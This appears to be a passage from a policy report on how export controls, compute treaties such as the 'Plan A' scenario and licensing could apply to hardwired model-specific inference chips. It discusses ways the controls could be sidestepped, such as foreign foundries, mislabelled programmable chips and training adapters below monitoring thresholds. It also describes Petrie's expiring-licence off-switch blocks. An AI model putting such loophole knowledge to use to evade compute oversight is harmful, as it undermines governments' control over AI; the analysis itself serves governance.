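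The HNLPU is meant to replace a great many GPUs, yet each of its 16 chips would have a TPP below every threshold. The system's predicted throughput is 249,960 tokens a second, at about 10 billion operations per token, or 156 trillion operations a second per chip. At 8 bits, that gives a TPP of about 1,250 per chip.

The formula works poorly for chips with no general arithmetic because it combines training capacity and inference speed, which regulators care about separately. The HC1's useful capacity for training is the roughly 10 trillion operations a second in its attention and adapter circuits, or a TPP of 160 at 16 bits, but it runs Llama 3.1 8B faster than any GPU. BIS could count only the circuits in which both operands can change, and separately ask how many tokens a second the chip produces and from which model.

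A foundry that exports a chip made in a 16-nanometre process or finer must also presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It can rebut this presumption with a statement from a BIS-approved or BIS-authorised chip designer. The 2025 text also let the foundry rebut it by showing that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors or, if the chip had no HBM, fewer than 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The HC1 would not have qualified because it has 53 billion transistors, although many of them only store weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS narrowed the options further in November for designers without either status. AMD can presumably give the necessary statement for Taalas's chips, but a new company might not be able to.

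### Sales to China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences for exporting controlled AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case decisions for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth, which includes HBM, below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 is within both limits. The change applies only to exports from the United States, so BIS would still normally refuse a licence for a card shipped to China straight from Taiwan.

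The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its American sales, measured in total processing performance (TPP). The Chinese buyer must screen its own users and describe its physical security. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the declared TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which data enters and leaves the chip) and amount of memory in the package.

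None of these figures identifies the model in an MSIC. Two chips with the same base and different weights could produce the same results in every test, and the laboratory would have no reason to check which one it had. The exporter must explain any change in the specifications since launch, but a respin can leave them unchanged.

The bandwidth limit has an odd effect too. It caps a GPU's speed for one user at:

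6,500 GB per second ÷ 4 GB for a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B = 1,625 tokens per second

The HC1 runs inference about ten times as fast as GPUs and uses no HBM, so a limit on HBM that slows inference on GPUs would not slow it on an MSIC.

The rule leaves unclear whether a respin counts as a new product under the export cap. If it does, very few chips with a Chinese-language model could be exported, because they would have few American buyers. If it does not, large American sales of a chip with a harmless model would allow more exports of a chip with a much more capable model on the same base.

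### Rented computing

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export limits through data centres in third countries.

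Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards this threshold, and that the duty can arise years after the sale if the data centre takes on new customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to give information about its customers.

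*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At 16 bits, that limit equals about 2,760 HC1 cards, which together have only as much general arithmetic capacity as 28 H200s. The same legal limit therefore allows very different amounts of training capacity, depending on the chip. If the HC1 uses 8-bit inputs and its peak speed is no higher than its speed for one user, the cards fall outside 3A090, and a Chinese company could rent any number of them.

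The Vanguard USA also reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, so BIS is willing to exempt a use it considers harmless. An exemption for MSICs would be easier to check in one respect, because a data centre cannot secretly switch a hardwired chip to other work, as it can with recommender hardware. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so AMD or anyone else can still ask how it will count such chips.

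### The model leaves with the chip

Exporting an MSIC also exports its model, since a well-equipped buyer could read the weights from the metal. This would matter a great deal for a leading model with secret weights.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 4E091 to US export controls, covering the weights of certain advanced closed models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed the entry along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Unless another control applies, officials could now clear a chip containing a secret leading model for export after reviewing only the chip's computing performance.

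Exporting the masks is a second way to export a model. The Federal Register lists a worldwide control on masks for extreme ultraviolet light, but Liu and colleagues deliberately put the HNLPU's weights in layers that ordinary masks can print. Other controls cover masks with certain phase-shift layers and masks for chips listed in a different entry, so whether the weight masks are controlled would depend on the details. If they were not, a foreign foundry with a stock of half-finished wafers could use them to add the model.

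### A treaty's limits and Plan A

The draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict what anyone may do with chips, whereas export rules try to keep chips away from particular countries. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Existing models could stay in use, and MSICs are best suited to running them.

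The coalition would also find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. How many HC1 cards this would allow depends entirely on the conversion:

| What the inspectors compare | HC1 cards equal to 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| General arithmetic | About 1,600 |
| TPP, with 8-bit inputs and one user | About 118 |
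| Tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 users on each GPU | About 6 |

The first row is the right choice if the aim is to prevent unapproved training. The last row would make sense only if the coalition also wanted to limit how much people use existing models. The draft agreement favours tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips because finer control would allow wider use with fewer inspections. Fixed weights could serve the same purpose for the one model they contain.

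The limits on training would not restrict adapters. The four-hour adapter run described earlier takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/2,400 of the 10²² at which monitoring starts. One HC1 would need about 14 months of continuous work to reach that threshold. If inspectors counted only the adapter training and not the original training of Llama, the owner could train thousands of adapters without telling anyone. Any limit on adapters would have to come from the chip's licence.

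In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a more detailed scheme in *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A". The project recommends this scenario, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries move their AI chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites", which each side's auditors may inspect. Other auditors in the chip factories check that new chips go to whitesites too.

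*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the plan's rules. Factories, buyers and data centres must register and accept inspections, and buyers need permission to resell. The chips would eventually contain a mechanism that lets either country halt them. Data centres that train models must publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they run.

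Phones and laptops are exempt at first. Plan A estimates that someone would need to link 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which nobody could do secretly. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, governments could cap it and let companies trade permits. They could also have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, and exempt those chips from the cap.

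Alexander does not mention hardwired chips or explain how engineers would do this redesign. An MSIC is an obvious candidate for running a phone's language model, but it could not replace the graphics processor, which needs programmable arithmetic for games and video. A phone with an MSIC could therefore still help to train a model unless its manufacturer also restricted the graphics processor.

Plan A is less specific about who decides what. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes at length how governments would make computing visible to each other, but gives no procedures for making decisions. This gap would also affect licences for MSICs, because someone would have to decide which models are safe enough to build permanently into a chip.

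### What a licence could cover

A licence for MSICs could cover the model, the masks, the number of chips or the buyer. Separate approvals for each would work best, because a respin changes only some of them.

| Object | Who applies | What the authority checks | What a respin triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer | The commitment to the rounded weights, and safety tests of the same version | A new approval if any weight changes |
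| Masks | The chip's designer, with the foundry | That the weight masks match the commitment, and what the shared base can do | A check of the changed masks only |
| Number of chips | The foundry | Wafers started, chips finished and chips scrapped | A new quota, and an account of unsold old chips |
| Buyer | The seller, with details from the buyer | Identity, location, purpose, security and resale | A fresh review if the new model is more capable |

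Only the model approval has no counterpart in current US export rules. Suppose a developer wants to put a new model with 8 billion weights on 300,000 cards. It would submit the rounded weights, or a cryptographic commitment to them and access for testing, and the authority would decide whether the model was fit for a product that nobody can correct. This decision deserves more care than one about a hosted model, because a recall would reach only some of the chips. If the developer later changed 1,000 weights to remove a flaw, it would need a new approval, but the authority could limit its tests to what the change might affect.

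The authority would use the masks to examine the shared base once. It would record how much rewritable memory the base has, which circuits can multiply two changeable numbers, and whether anything outside the chip can write to the KV cache. These facts determine whether the chip should get lighter treatment. For each later model, the authority would check only the weight masks. If a manufacturer enlarged the SRAM, the authority would have to examine the base again.

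The easiest way to control the number of chips is to count wafers. At 60 chips a wafer, every ten extra wafers could add 600 undeclared chips. The foundry would have to keep the masks that encode the weights under seal between runs and destroy them once the quota was filled. Because chips can't be copied like files, a quota also limits the total harm the model could do, unless its weights are available online.

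Buyer approval could follow the January 2026 rule, with checks on customers and their users. For a modest model, the authority might drop this approval and let shops sell the chip freely. For a capable model, the chip's location and the computer around it matter more, because filters depend on them.

Two of the approvals need conditions on adapters. The mask approval would have to require a base that either has no adapter memory or accepts only signed adapters. A size limit would not be enough, because the rank-1 adapters that worked in Schulman and colleagues' tests take up only about 5 MB. If the base accepts signed adapters, the developer would submit each new one as an amendment to the model approval, and the buyer would agree not to load any others. A data centre could use network monitors to prove that it had kept to this agreement, but a private owner could not, so chips sold to the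 public should probably have no adapter memory.

### Authorisation that expires

Paper licences depend on someone noticing a violation. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. James Petrie, who also co-wrote the flexHEG proposal, would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip. Each block does some necessary job, such as an addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

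1. When the chip switches on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the authority.
3. The authority signs this number with its secret key and returns the result, which serves as the licence.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

An old licence is useless because the block generates a new number each time. The chip holds only the public key needed to check signatures, so it contains no secret for an attacker to extract. Petrie would fix this key in mask ROM, so a foundry could put the key and the model in an MSIC together.

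Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need up to 400 million, or about 0.75 per cent of the HC1's total. An intruder would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie's main test case is a secret project with a billion dollars, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that possesses the chips as a harder case, and suggests mixing several block designs so that no single flaw defeats them all. No one has yet shown that the design works in a real chip.

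For MSICs, licensing would be most useful when a model turned out to be flawed. If licences lasted a week, a million chips with a dangerous fault would stop within a week of the authority deciding not to renew them, even if their owners had ignored a recall. The authority could also sell licences for a set number of tokens. An HC1 at full speed produces about 1.5 billion tokens a day, so an owner with a smaller allowance would have to renew sooner or run the chip less.

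The off-switch requires keys and servers, which hardwiring made unnecessary for the main weights. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block a day, which would require about 23,000 signatures a second. If the connection fails for longer than a licence lasts, honest owners can't use their chips. Anyone who steals the secret key can license any chip, and destroying the key would disable all of them. Petrie proposes keeping backups in different places and requiring several independent parties to act together.

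Such a licensing system could be justified for a capable model on hundreds of thousands of data-centre cards. It would be unsuitable for a hearing aid, which could stop working because a government server was offline, and pointless for a chip whose weights are already on the internet.

### Objections to lighter rules

A government could let people own approved MSICs without registering, exclude the chips from its count of training chips, and exempt data centres that use them from the inspections that GPU data centres face. Opponents could object that this is either too much control or too little.

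Many critics of Plan A fear control over private computing. One reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten worries less about phones than about a home workstation built from old server parts, and especially dislikes hardware with built-in limits on what its owner may do. Alexander replies that the rules resemble those for controlled medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies but hardly affect anyone else. He guesses that they would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying their regulation is. He adds that the US government introduced customer checks and laboratory tests in January 2026 without any such outcry.

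His reassurance relies partly on price. An H100 costs about $40,000, so people can be sure that no cheaper device contains one. This would not hold for MSICs such as Li's proposed $167 device, which a rule written for "AI chips" in general could easily cover. Lighter rules for MSICs would spare private owners a burden meant for data centres. An MSIC also works without an account, and nobody can remotely change its main weights or read its owner's conversations unless the device around it allows this. Plan A would ban training new open-weight models after 2030, but a hardwired chip could still give people a private model.

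The reader's complaint still has some force. The owner of an MSIC cannot load a model of their choice, and data centres that replaced GPUs with MSICs would leave fewer programmable chips for hobbyists to buy second-hand. The best answer is to make the lighter rules an option and keep ordinary graphics cards on sale.

A second objection is that licences favour large companies. A $1 million review would add a fifth to the cost of an assumed $5 million respin, and the chips would have to produce another 12 trillion tokens to pay for it. Delay would cost more. In the earlier example of a model with four months left for sales, a two-month review would halve that time, and the operator would have to sell about 1.3 trillion tokens a day to break even, instead of 550 billion. Large companies can absorb this, and AMD already owns the maker of the only working MSIC. Holland & Knight notes that designers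 based in some countries, including Israel, cannot get "authorised" status under the November rule and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

An authority could reduce the disadvantage by approving each shared base once, testing the model while the foundry prepares the lower layers, and exempting small runs of modest models. It could also require the owner of an approved base to print other companies' models on it at a published price. Plan A addresses concentration by requiring companies to publish their training methods, and predicts that about ten companies will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power in 2035. Alexander is less confident, since a government could adopt the ban on open weights but drop the duty to publish.

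The remaining objection is that foundries outside an agreement would ignore the licensing rules. They could hardwire unapproved models or, more dangerously, sell programmable chips labelled as MSICs. A simple rule would address much of the second problem. Only chips from a monitored foundry would qualify for lighter treatment, and inspectors would count every other AI chip as programmable until its owner proved otherwise. Falsely labelling an outside foundry's chip as an MSIC would then not earn it lighter treatment at an inspected site.

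The rule would not stop an outside foundry from printing a dangerous model. Li's design uses a 28-nanometre process, so the foundry might not need the most advanced machines, though it would need more silicon. It would still need the weights, which is a reason to guard them and control the masks that contain them. Someone with the weights and a few GPUs could run the same model without a foundry, so unlicensed MSICs would mainly make leaked weights cheaper and faster to run. They would add far less to a country's training capacity than the same number of smuggled GPUs.
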